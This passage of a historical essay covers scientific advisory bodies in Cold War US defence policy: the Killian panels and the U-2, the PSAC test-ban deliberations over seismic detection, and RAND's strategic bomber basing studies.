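The panel wanted the National Security Council to recognize the Air Force's ICBM as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as quoted in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *February 13, 1955*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* reports that Eisenhower and the council did so in September 1955, and that only the president could change the missile's priority.

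White's order of May 1954 had already made Atlas the Air Force's top priority. The panel helped make it a priority for the whole government, as did Gardner, Schriever and von Neumann, who briefed the council on 28 July 1955. The council's staff drafted the decision from that briefing. In November the Defense Department cut the number of offices that had to review missile decisions from 42 to 10, following a plan from an Air Force committee whose members included Schriever and Vincent Ford, formerly of Killian's staff.

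The panel had more influence on intermediate-range missiles. It recommended a separate 1,500-mile missile, which could reach the Soviet Union from allied territory or ships. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the council on 4 August that his department had decided years before not to push such a weapon. Stassen said that decision now looked wrong, because a shorter-range missile could offset a Soviet lead in ICBMs. Eisenhower broadly agreed with Stassen but wanted only a few missiles as a deterrent, and said he would want to "take off for the Argentine" if each side could fire a thousand a day.

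By the end of 1955 the Pentagon had approved two such missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Thor's engineers saved time by borrowing the engine, guidance and nose cone from Atlas. Air Force leaders reasonably protested that having both missiles was wasteful, since the two did nearly the same job.

The Navy at first joined the Army on Jupiter, a liquid-fueled rocket that was awkward and dangerous to carry at sea. In 1956 scientists at a Navy summer study, Edward Teller among them, predicted that a much lighter warhead would be ready by the early 1960s. The Navy then left Jupiter to develop Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile, and first launched it from a submerged submarine in July 1960. Killian's panel had helped start this work, but Polaris in its final form owed more to the 1956 study.

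### Land's group and the U-2

Land had invented instant photography and founded the Polaroid Corporation. He preferred committees that could fit into a taxi, and his group had six members, including Baker and the physicist Edward Purcell. Land recalled "asking questions that these high-ranking officers couldn't answer" about the Soviet Union. In 1953 the best pictures the United States had of the Soviet interior were still German ones from the Second World War, which covered nothing east of the Urals.

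In August 1954 Philip Strong of the CIA showed Land a drawing of the Lockheed CL-282, the aircraft that became the U-2. Its designer, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, had put long glider-like wings on the body of a jet fighter and built the airframe to withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity instead of the military standard of 5.33. These choices saved weight, which mattered because a jet engine at 70,000 feet produces only about 6 percent of its sea-level thrust. The aircraft would have no guns and no conventional wheels. General Curtis LeMay, who headed the Strategic Air Command, had walked out of a briefing on it, and in June the Air Force had rejected the design as too unusual. The Air Force also objected to the single engine, but a second would not have saved the aircraft over Soviet territory, because losing either one would have forced it down to about 34,000 feet, within reach of fighters.

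Land telephoned Baker and said, "Jim, I think I have the plane you are after." Over the next two months the group worked out a complete system. Baker designed a camera and lenses for the aircraft, and experts from Kodak and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney advised on film and power. The members decided that civilians should fly the plane because they feared a military flight deep into Soviet territory could start a war. They chose the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was reluctant because he preferred human spies and did not want to take on a military project.

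Early in November, Land and Killian took the proposal to Eisenhower, who asked many hard questions and approved it on condition that it stay outside the Defense Department's bureaucracy. Land then wrote to Dulles that the CIA should "assert your first right to pioneer" in scientific intelligence, and enclosed a plan to have the aircraft operating within 20 months for $22 million. Eisenhower formally approved thirty aircraft at a conference on 24 November, less than eleven weeks after the panel's first meetings and three months before its final report. *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (Goodpaster, 1954) records the approval. Lockheed delivered the aircraft on time and under budget, and a U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956.

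The Air Force's engineers had been right on one important point, their objection to Johnson's unproven General Electric engine. One of them, Major John Seaberg, told the panel's scientists on 18 November that the CL-282 could match its rivals only with a Pratt & Whitney J57, the engine the U-2 went on to use.

Land's group was wrong to tell Dulles that the aircraft had "a good chance of avoiding detection". Soviet radars tracked the first flights, and Moscow protested. Earlier advocates had reasoned from the American radars that the Soviet Union received during the war, but Pedlow and Welzenbach point out that Soviet engineers had since developed better ones. In a 1953 memo, a Lockheed employee had claimed only that such an aircraft could evade nearly all Soviet defenses "until about 1960". On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. Khrushchev walked out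 of a summit in Paris and the Soviet government put Powers on trial, although Land's group had thought that an unarmed civilian aircraft would cause little offense even if the Russians identified it.

### From the U-2 to CORONA

By then Land was working on a replacement. In response to the 1955 report, the CIA had made his group a permanent scientific board and added Killian and Wiesner. Land chaired it for ten years. The Air Force was already developing a reconnaissance satellite, an idea RAND had studied since the 1940s, but its preferred method of scanning film in orbit and radioing the pictures to the ground was years from working well.

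Killian and Land favored a simpler satellite that would drop its exposed film to earth in a capsule. In February 1958, when Killian was White House science adviser, they persuaded Eisenhower to make this a separate secret program, CORONA, under the CIA and the Air Force. The launch vehicle combined a second stage with Thor, the intermediate-range missile that had grown out of the panel's 1955 recommendation.

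On 19 August 1960, after about a dozen failed missions, an Air Force plane over the Pacific caught a parachuting capsule containing the first film from orbit. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. Officials later learned from U-2 and satellite photographs that they had overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, including the Bison force that had alarmed Eisenhower in 1954.

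### The panels and their allies

The panels' influence is hard to separate from that of officials who already wanted the same programs. Gardner chose von Neumann, framed his question, and probably had a good idea of the answer. Schriever then managed Atlas through years of disputes over money and contractors. *USAF's Missile Program*, a 1964 retrospective in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits the Teapot Committee with establishing that "the job could be done" and the president's priority with securing the money. The committee may have saved a year or two, but even without it the Air Force would probably have sped up Atlas once fusion warheads became light enough, if only to keep another agency from taking over the missile.

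Land's group made a larger difference. Gardner and Strong supported the CL-282, but the Air Force had rejected it and Dulles did not want it. Neither supporter could overrule them, but Land and Killian could go to the president. Pedlow and Welzenbach give most of the credit to the determination of "a small group of prominent scientists". They relied heavily on interviews with Land, Baker and Killian some thirty years later, so they may have given the scientists too much credit. Still, the Air Force's rejection and its contract for a rival aircraft are strong evidence that without Land's group the U-2 would have come later or not at all.

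But Land's group was no longer neutral. Baker was designing the camera for an aircraft he was recommending, and he and Land later advised, as members of the CIA's board, on a program they had helped create. They were much better at inventing a system than at questioning it, and a less committed reviewer might have caught a mistake like the weak radar assumption.

A panel that had disbanded also could not protect its recommendations. In 1956 Donald Quarles, the new Air Force secretary, kept sending back Schriever's plans until the missile budget for the next fiscal year fell from $1.67 billion to $1.34 billion. Gardner had already resigned in protest over missile funding. In the summer of 1957, although Atlas was supposedly still the country's highest priority, Wilson restricted contractors' overtime and suspended production plans for Thor and Jupiter. He reversed course on 5 October, the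 day after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and approved a plan that included four squadrons each of Atlas and a second ICBM, Titan.

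## A standing committee in the White House: PSAC

After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave scientists a permanent place on his staff. On 3 November 1957 he created the post of special assistant for science and technology and appointed Killian to it. On 21 November he moved the Science Advisory Committee into the White House as PSAC and enlarged it, according to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977). The committee nominated its own chairman, and each successive science adviser chaired it.

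As special assistant, Killian worked full time for the president, saw him directly and attended meetings of the National Security Council. As chairman, he led 17 part-time members who came to Washington for two days a month and kept their ordinary jobs. Members worked with Top Secret papers, including data on nuclear weapon design. About a dozen staff scientists served both Killian and the committee. The part-time members therefore had their chairman in the White House every day, but he was also the president's employee.

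Panels did the detailed work, and several hundred scientists served on them over the years. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed 37 subjects in a record of its first eighteen months. Eisenhower asked for a plan for space, the secretary of state wanted advice on surprise attack, and the head of the government's overseas information agency wanted a review of Voice of America's transmitters. The members chose other subjects themselves.

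A panel usually reported to Killian, and the full committee discussed its findings before he took them to the president or the agency concerned. The six-member antisubmarine panel, for example, concluded after more than nine months of study that the Navy could not cope with submarines that launched missiles. The panel sent its report to the Navy for comment before it went to the secretary of defense. When Killian briefed Eisenhower on missile defense and warning in March 1959, he asked that Defense Department officials attend, according to *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary series. Officials who attended could correct mistakes on the spot and could not complain later that the scientists had bypassed them.

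### The test ban: from a question to the Bethe report

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and nuclear testing became a worldwide political issue. Eisenhower was interested in a ban, but Strauss and the Pentagon opposed one. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records that Rabi brought Eisenhower a new argument from the old committee on 29 October 1957. The scientists believed that Soviet warheads had a defect that would make them explode early and weakly if a 100-kiloton explosion occurred within several miles at high altitude. If the Soviets kept testing, they would probably discover the flaw, so the scientists thought the United States should consider halting tests soon.

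Strauss questioned the study's assumptions. Rabi told Eisenhower that it had been a great mistake for Eisenhower to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence, who wanted testing to continue. Eisenhower asked the rival scientists to meet and "resolve a common view".

In January 1958 a small PSAC panel turned the dispute into questions that specialists could study. It asked what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if tests stopped, and whether anyone could detect cheating. The National Security Council gave the job to a working group under Hans Bethe. Of its ten members, only Bethe came from a university. The others worked for the armed forces, the Defense Department, the AEC, the CIA or the weapons laboratories.

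According to the group's findings, published as *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, explosions in the air or at the surface were fairly easy to detect, but underground explosions were much harder because they shake the earth as earthquakes do. Each year, about 2,500 disturbances in the Soviet Union and China exceeded a certain size (censors have removed the figure from the published text). With about 45 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, analysts could identify 88 percent of them as earthquakes, leaving some 300 unexplained. To prove that one of these was a bomb, inspectors would have to find the spot and drill for radioactive debris. The group therefore called for about 70 observation stations of all kinds, mobile inspection teams and some flights over Soviet and Chinese territory.

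Bethe's group could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage, and Killian's office passed the report to the council without recommendations. Later accounts often miss this. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) says the group found large political advantages in a ban and proposed 24 stations, and *Summary of Print Volume III*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, says the group supported a suspension, but neither account matches the report. Teller's complaint that the group ignored deliberate evasion was also too strong. Its members discussed secret tests at length and warned that compressible material around a bomb could weaken its signal.

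### From technical findings to a recommendation

PSAC discussed the report at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. Its members concluded that a halt would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that it was therefore "greatly to the technical advantage of the U.S." to get an agreement soon after Hardtack, the coming American test series.

Strauss accepted the technical finding that the United States led in warheads, but whether to freeze that lead depended on what each country needed its warheads for and how the Soviet government would behave. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed a record of a 26 April meeting at which Killian separated the working group's findings from the committee's "broader military and technical point of view". One of the committee's reasons was a diplomatic forecast that an early move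 on nuclear tests would make it harder for Moscow to demand a ban on missile tests as well.

Donald Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, replied that the two countries needed different weapons, so a halt would affect them unequally. The Bethe report partly supported him, since American submarine missiles had to fly farther and needed lighter warheads. Strauss predicted that negotiators would cut the 70 stations to 10 or fewer. He was largely right. By early 1963 American officials thought seven automatic stations on Soviet territory might be enough, although detection had improved by then.

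Dulles leaned towards a suspension mainly because he feared the "moral isolation" of the United States and the loss of allies. PSAC's advice made that position easier to defend, since Strauss could no longer present a halt as something only diplomats wanted. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) also treats the committee's arguments as one of the changes that broke the stalemate in 1958. The Soviet Union's announcement at the end of March that it was stopping its own tests was another, and probably put more pressure on Eisenhower than the committee's arguments did.

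### Geneva and the "big hole"

At Eisenhower's suggestion, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 as the Conference of Experts. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the Americans. To tell bombs from earthquakes, the experts relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. Background noise hides this first movement when the event is small, so more stations are needed.

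The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion that the governments wanted to detect. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. PSAC's Wolfgang Panofsky recalled that Soviet scientists always thought detection easier than the Americans did. Panofsky (2005) points out in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe* that this difference suited both governments, since Moscow wanted few inspectors and Washington wanted many.

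The conference ended on 21 August. The next day, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, and formal negotiations began on 31 October. But the data on underground tests came from a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of 1957, as Time magazine later complained. Two larger underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than the experts had expected. Many more earthquakes could therefore be mistaken for a five-kiloton bomb, and the smallest explosion the Geneva network could reliably identify rose to about 20 kilotons.

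Dulles wanted to keep the new data secret and let the Soviets take the blame if the talks failed. PSAC instead issued a statement through the White House on 5 January 1959. Panofsky recalled that the members expected the information to come out anyway and thought withholding it would damage the credibility of American scientists.

Then Albert Latter of RAND found a way to muffle a test. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure at the walls is too low to crush the rock. The rock springs back and sends out a much weaker wave. Latter calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, which thought the factor was more likely to be ten.

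In September 1959 American and British experts estimated how the Geneva network would perform on a year's earthquakes in the Soviet Union if it had the better equipment that Berkner's panel had proposed. The figures come from *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The first column gives the size of bomb that would produce the same signal without a cavity.

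| Equivalent explosion | Earthquakes a year | Detected | Identified as earthquakes | Detected but unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 kiloton | 1,200 | 750 | 5 | 745 |
| 1–2 kilotons | 675 | 670 | 30 | 640 |
| 2–5 kilotons | 385 | 385 | 85 | 300 |
| Above 5 kilotons | 290 | 290 | 260 | 30 |

A cavity that weakened the seismic signal tenfold would make a 30-kiloton test look like a 3-kiloton one and hide it among 300 unexplained earthquakes. The experts did not know whether anyone could dig such a cavity in secret, or at what cost, and thought they might not find out for years.

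Bethe, who favored a ban, presented the theory to the Soviet scientists in Geneva late in 1959. The American delegation hoped it would not look like sabotage coming from him. The Soviets seemed stunned. They accepted the physics but asked why a government that wanted a treaty was inventing ways to cheat on it.

Scientists could estimate the number of unexplained earthquakes, but politicians had to decide how many to tolerate and how many inspections would deter cheating. In February 1960 the United States proposed about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and would have considered five or six, while Khrushchev offered two or three. PSAC's members also made political judgments. They began one presentation, which Herter passed on in *Letter From Herter to McCone*, by telling Eisenhower they feared that the talks would fail and the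 world would blame the United States.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground. Khrushchev had rejected a similar but narrower treaty that Eisenhower proposed in April 1959. The final version needed no inspectors. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on a large underground program in return for their support. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, so the treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow weapons development.

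Richards and Zavales show that American estimates after 1958 were much too pessimistic. At the time, seismologists related a bomb's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, m, by m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, so a magnitude of 4.75 meant about 19 kilotons. Later measurements for the main Soviet test site gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the same magnitude meant only 2.5 kilotons. Earthquakes were also less frequent than the seismologists had assumed. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963.

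Berkner's panel had helped bring about this improvement. It recommended about $18 million a year for equipment and basic research in seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million, and the government provided the money. But the results came too late for the treaty.

### Space, the nuclear aircraft and the war plan

PSAC had its quickest success in space policy. A five-member panel under Edward Purcell recommended a new civilian agency, built on an existing aeronautics research body. PSAC presented the plan to the National Security Council on 6 March 1958, and the government created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) later that year. The panel's task was politically easy because Eisenhower had asked for the advice and wanted civilian control.

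The Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for very long periods. In February 1958 a panel under the physicist Robert Bacher reported that nobody could yet build one that met the service's requirements, and advised concentrating on a reliable high-temperature reactor. An Air Force board and a Pentagon panel had already reached the same conclusion about the aircraft. The program continued anyway until Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Also in 1958, PSAC's missile panel recommended dropping the Jupiter missile and keeping only Thor, but the government deployed both.

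In 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had officers at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha combine the services' nuclear targets into a single war plan. Eisenhower supported Gates over the Navy's objections, but in November he sent Kistiakowsky, his science adviser since July 1959, to examine the work. Kistiakowsky found that the planners had assigned far more weapons than they needed. Eisenhower was dismayed by the plan's potential for "overkill", according to the State Department's summary, but he had only weeks left in office. The plan took effect in 1961 without major changes.

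### Access under three presidents

Simmons, relying partly on unnamed insiders, calls Eisenhower's last three years in office the advisers' "honeymoon". Killian and Kistiakowsky were not personal friends of Eisenhower, but he respected them and they could see him easily. The other members saw much less of him. In one memorandum, Goodpaster recorded a meeting between Eisenhower and the committee after an interval of "some months".

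Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had a closer and more informal relationship with his president. But Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, had a growing staff, and Wiesner lost some of his direct access on defense. Wiesner also had to cover more subjects, including pesticides and medical research. In 1962 his staff became a permanent White House agency, the Office of Science and Technology, and some scientists began to see it as a rival with its own programs to promote.

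Donald Hornig, who served Lyndon Johnson, had little access to him. He wrote memos so long and complicated that Johnson's staff had to attach short explanations. Hornig could get small projects approved with help from other White House aides, such as Joseph Califano. In these years PSAC produced some of its most impressive studies, on pollution, the oceans and the world's food supply, but they had little influence on policy.

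Meanwhile the Pentagon had acquired its own scientists. In January 1958 PSAC's members had recommended that a senior defense official take charge of all military research. Later that year the government created the post of director of defense research and engineering, ranked just below the deputy secretary. The first director was Herbert York, a PSAC member, who returned to the committee in 1964, according to the Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*. Harold Brown, who had served in Bethe's working group, held the post under Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961.

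McNamara also hired economists, several of them from RAND, to compare weapons by cost and effectiveness. Wiesner boasted that PSAC's panels gave him sounder information than McNamara got from the services or from Brown. Even if Wiesner was right, McNamara's staff worked on these questions every day, and McNamara could act on their answers. PSAC continued to review doubtful projects, such as a military spaceplane and a satellite interceptor. But McNamara needed the committee less because he had his own experts, and a president who trusted him had less reason to ask for a second opinion. Those experts could not replace PSAC as a check on the Pentagon, because they worked for the man who ran it.

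### How independent were the members?

Critics could point to the membership. According to *President's Science Advisory Committee Members*, the 1958 committee had eighteen members including Killian, and half of them came from MIT, Harvard, the California Institute of Technology or Bell Laboratories. York then worked for the Defense Department. By 1960 only seven of the eighteen members came from those four institutions, but the committee included the director of Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, and a vice president of Combustion Engineering, which built reactors.

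One of Simmons's informants called the early committee "an old boy network", partly as praise, because the members knew one another's strengths and weaknesses and worked well together. Many had been colleagues during the war at Los Alamos or on radar at MIT. Simmons says all of them had, but James Doolittle had spent the war commanding air forces.

PSAC's members also tended to agree with one another. Bethe's working group, which included members from the AEC, the Pentagon and the CIA, could not decide whether a test halt would help the United States. PSAC, with nobody from the AEC and only York from the Pentagon, settled the matter in three days. Teller and Lawrence, the best-known scientific opponents of a ban, were not members. PSAC may have been right, but a different selection of equally qualified physicists would probably have given Eisenhower different advice.

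Panofsky replied that the system brought in people of all views where the technical facts were in dispute. In 1959 he chaired a panel on secret tests in space, whose members included Bethe and Teller. The panel agreed unanimously that such tests were possible but would take enormous effort. PSAC reported the finding about effort without trying to judge what it meant for a treaty.

The members' conduct is better evidence of their independence than their résumés. Most of them wanted a test ban, but they published data that made one harder to get. Two Bell Laboratories executives sat on the committee while Bell was developing the Nike-Zeus missile defense system, yet PSAC advised Eisenhower not to count on it before the mid-1960s. Their record is weaker on proposals that would benefit physics. In April 1959 PSAC recommended a large new electron accelerator at Stanford, and Eisenhower approved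 it. Panofsky, who directed Stanford's high-energy physics laboratory, had just chaired the panel on tests in space and was a member of the committee by 1960.

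## Research paid for by one military service: RAND

Unlike PSAC's part-time members, RAND's researchers worked full time, in Santa Monica, California. A RAND team could spend years on one question, with access to war plans that few university scientists ever saw. But the Air Force paid for nearly all of RAND's work in its first decade, so the researchers' salaries came from the service whose plans they were judging.

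### A contract with room to choose

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power after the war. He and several Douglas Aircraft Company executives conceived Project RAND, short for research and development, and the Air Forces placed it inside Douglas. *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates the project to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* gives 1946.

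Curtis LeMay, then in charge of research for the Army Air Forces, gave the project its first assignment, a study of whether a satellite was feasible. He allowed three weeks for it because he knew the Navy had commissioned two companies to report on the same subject. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a volume of anniversary essays, the report came in two days before the Navy's. Although LeMay's request came from rivalry with another service, the engineers answered it seriously. Their report attracted little attention at the time but proved a good forecast of what rockets would make possible a dozen years later.

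RAND's researchers compared aircraft, which was awkward while they worked for Douglas, a company that sold aircraft. In February 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff approved separating RAND from Douglas, and on 14 May RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million without interest and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. Franklin Collbohm, a Douglas executive who had directed the project, remained RAND's president until 1967.

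RAND's founders wanted it to study nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, especially long-term problems, and to choose its own subjects "as much as possible". The Air Staff, the service's headquarters staff, could also ask it questions. Because the Air Force paid for a broad program, an analyst who thought the Air Staff had asked the wrong question could work on a different one without finding a new contract.

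### Paxson's bomber study

During World War II, operations researchers mostly advised commanders on how to use the equipment they already had. Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, wanted to choose equipment that nobody had built yet. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, he used the term "systems analysis" for the study of a military operation together with all the activities around it. For a bomber, those include bases, fuel, maintenance and the enemy's fighters.

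The analyst sets a job, such as destroying a list of targets, estimates what it would cost to do it with each possible force, including the aircraft the enemy would shoot down, and picks the cheapest. The analyst can also fix the budget and pick the force that would destroy the most targets.

Paxson finished the first large study of this type in 1950. He compared a huge number of combinations of aircraft and bombs to find the bomber force that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union for its cost. He recommended a cheap turboprop, bought in large numbers, with many of the aircraft flying as decoys. For example, if Soviet defenses can shoot down 100 aircraft in a raid and the United States has 50 atomic bombs, the defenders can destroy all 50 bombers if they go alone. If 150 identical aircraft without bombs go with them, the defenders on average hit half of the bomb carriers, and 25 get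 through.

Air Force leaders rejected the turboprop. They wanted speed and altitude, and had already switched the planned B-52 from propellers to jets. They were defending that choice, but they also had a good objection. Paxson had measured success in damage per dollar and put no value on the crews' lives, so his method favored a cheap aircraft that the enemy would shoot down often. The pilots who ran the service were unlikely to accept this.

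The episode showed RAND's analysts how much their results depended on what they chose to count. Paxson had also calculated the best force for one set of guesses about Soviet defenses years ahead, and other guesses could have produced a different force. Later teams compared fewer systems under many assumptions. In *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, Fisher (1966) set the more modest aim to "sharpen the intuition and judgment of the decisionmaker" and thought true optimization extremely difficult for long-range military decisions.

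### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the work with Fred Hoffman, Henry Rowen and Robert Lutz. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers first, so they expected a list of sites that would make an American attack most effective. Wohlstetter's team instead asked how much of the force would survive if the Soviet Union attacked first.

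*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) described the Air Force's plan for its bombers in 1956. The main bomber was the B-47, and the Air Force expected to have about 1,600 of them. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling, but even the nearest American bases were about 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The bombers would spend peacetime mostly in the United States and would therefore move overseas when war began.

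The team compared this plan with four alternatives. Bombers could operate from better-defended bases near the Soviet Union, or from intermediate bases farther back. They could also fly from the United States and refuel on the way, either from tanker aircraft or by landing briefly overseas.

Extending a bomber's range with tankers was expensive because each added tanker extended it by less than the one before. A B-47 force with enough tankers to reach 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one limited to 1,750 miles, and a force able to reach 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. A refueling base on the ground added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base.

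Bases near the enemy saved fuel but exposed the aircraft to attack. A 40-kiloton bomb that missed by 4,000 feet, a typical error, would destroy or badly damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft standing in the open. Even in the United States, 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if the crews had too little warning. A figure of 85 percent had also alarmed Trevor Gardner in early 1954. With enough warning, the crews could fly the bombers away and losses would fall below 20 percent, but warning times overseas were usually too short.

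The team then estimated how much it would cost over three years to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets with each system. They assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first and keep attacking the bases during the campaign. The figures below are in billions of dollars and leave out the value of equipment the Air Force already had. Wohlstetter and colleagues gave no figure for intermediate bases under the heaviest attack.

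| Bombers' bases and refueling | 30 Soviet bombs | 120 Soviet bombs | 240 Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, landing overseas to refuel | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| United States, refueling only in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 |
| Near the Soviet Union | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| Intermediate, around the Soviet periphery | 32.0 | 50.2 | – |

Moving the bases partway back was a poor compromise. The bombers needed more tankers but remained outside the American radar network, so their crews still could not count on enough warning to escape.

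The differences were larger under a fixed budget. The next table assumes a budget of $40 billion and 120 Soviet bombs. The number of aircraft left is the number bought minus the number lost on the ground, and doesn't account for losses in the air.

| Bombers' bases and refueling | B-47s bought | Lost on the ground | Left | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, landing overseas to refuel | 3,787 | 650 | 3,137 | 501 |
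| Near the Soviet Union | 3,767 | 1,950 | 1,817 | 165 |
| United States, refueling only in the air | 2,197 | 650 | 1,547 | 88 |

The first two systems include almost the same number of bombers, but the first destroys three times as many targets. The second loses three times as many bombers on the ground and sends fewer on each raid. Soviet defenses can shoot down only a limited number of aircraft at a time, so when a raid is large enough to overwhelm them, most of the additional bombers get through.

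Wohlstetter's team therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them at overseas bases near Soviet territory only to refuel, for two or three hours at irregular times. The Soviet Union could use more bombs if the United States added bases, or bigger bombs if it strengthened shelters, but neither would destroy bombers that were not at the base. When the team tested the systems against a Soviet force stronger than the planners had prepared for, the recommended system still destroyed about 265 targets, compared with 67 for the system of bases near the Soviet Union and 13 for air refueling.

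Officials later discovered that the estimate of Soviet bombers had been too high, which makes the 85 percent figure doubtful as a forecast but weakens the recommendation less. With only 30 Soviet bombs, the system with bases near the Soviet Union loses 580 bombers on the ground, worth about $5.7 billion at the study's average cost. Without that expense, it would still cost $22.7 billion, compared with $18.3 billion for the preferred system.

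### From the calculations to the Air Force

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had argued that nearer bases were more efficient. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) took up his argument in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noting that the same force might mount more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from the United States. According to the final report, however, overseas basing required so much spending on supplies, defenses and bombers that never took off that it would destroy targets more slowly for the same money, even if each bomber could fly twice as often.

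Vandenberg asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the study. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the team finished it in 1953 and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. An Air Staff committee reviewed the work and reported that September. The full report, more than 300 pages long, came out only in April 1954, so RAND had done most of its persuading in person. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who wrote one of the 1996 essays, recalls that many in the Air Force disliked the proposal and that the researchers "did not endear themselves" by pressing it so hard.

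By the time of the full report, the Air Force was planning to keep some B-47 wings in the United States and send them through overseas bases to refuel. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growth of the Soviet stockpile, and noted that the Air Force already intended to operate its heavy bombers in a similar way. RAND probably sped up the change, but the Air Force might well have made it anyway.

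Builder credits the study with shifting American strategy from striking first to surviving an attack and striking back. The preferred system in the 1954 report needed slightly fewer tanker aircraft than the Air Force had planned, although Builder writes that the proposal required more reliance on them. The Air Force later bought hundreds of jet tankers, and so moved towards the method that Wohlstetter's team had found most expensive.

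### Unwelcome findings and missing questions

RAND's researchers kept telling the Air Force that its bombers were unsafe. In February 1954, two months before the basing report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses they were recommending for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against missiles that arrived without warning. In the 1956 report, RAND's staff told the Air Force that it would have "no adequate objective basis for deterrence" unless it changed its plans drastically. They also called some high-level war games misleading because the organizers had decided in advance how much warning the bombers would get.

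These were blunt findings to give the Air Force, which was paying for the work, but the remedy was to spend more on its bombers. The staff recommended about fifty measures, including shelters and better radar coverage, which would cost roughly 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense. They wrote that they had "nothing to contribute" on whether the country needed more B-52s or fewer. Congress and the defense secretary would have wanted an answer to that question, but the Air Force had less reason to ask it.

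The basing study had similar gaps. Its campaigns used only bombers that the Air Force already planned to buy, and nearly all the campaigns were against Soviet industry. The team did not compare these bombers with a Navy force that might do the same job, or consider whether the United States should plan to destroy Soviet industry at all. The researchers had to narrow the study somewhat to finish the calculation, but this also kept them away from the questions most likely to lead the Air Force to lose money or missions.

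Ideas that threatened the Air Force's image of itself did worse. In the 1970s some RAND researchers promoted pilotless aircraft, and in the 1980s others argued that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many strategic targets. Builder says that pilots disliked the first idea and the Strategic Air Command repeatedly rebuffed the second. He adds that innovators often had to get past "a nervous management" at RAND before they could argue with the Air Force. If managers discouraged a study, the Air Force would never have had to reject it, so the known disputes probably understate how much the funding affected RAND's work.

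### McNamara, new sponsors and Ellsberg

McNamara hired RAND economists including Rowen, Alain Enthoven and Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, who became the Pentagon's comptroller in 1961. They applied RAND's methods to the services' budgets, and McNamara cut the Air Force's planned B-70 bomber back to a few prototypes. The Air Force had paid to develop these methods, and its leaders were unhappy that McNamara was using them to overrule the service. They were also unhappy that RAND was taking contracts from his office, because RAND's researchers knew the Air Force's plans and weaknesses in detail.

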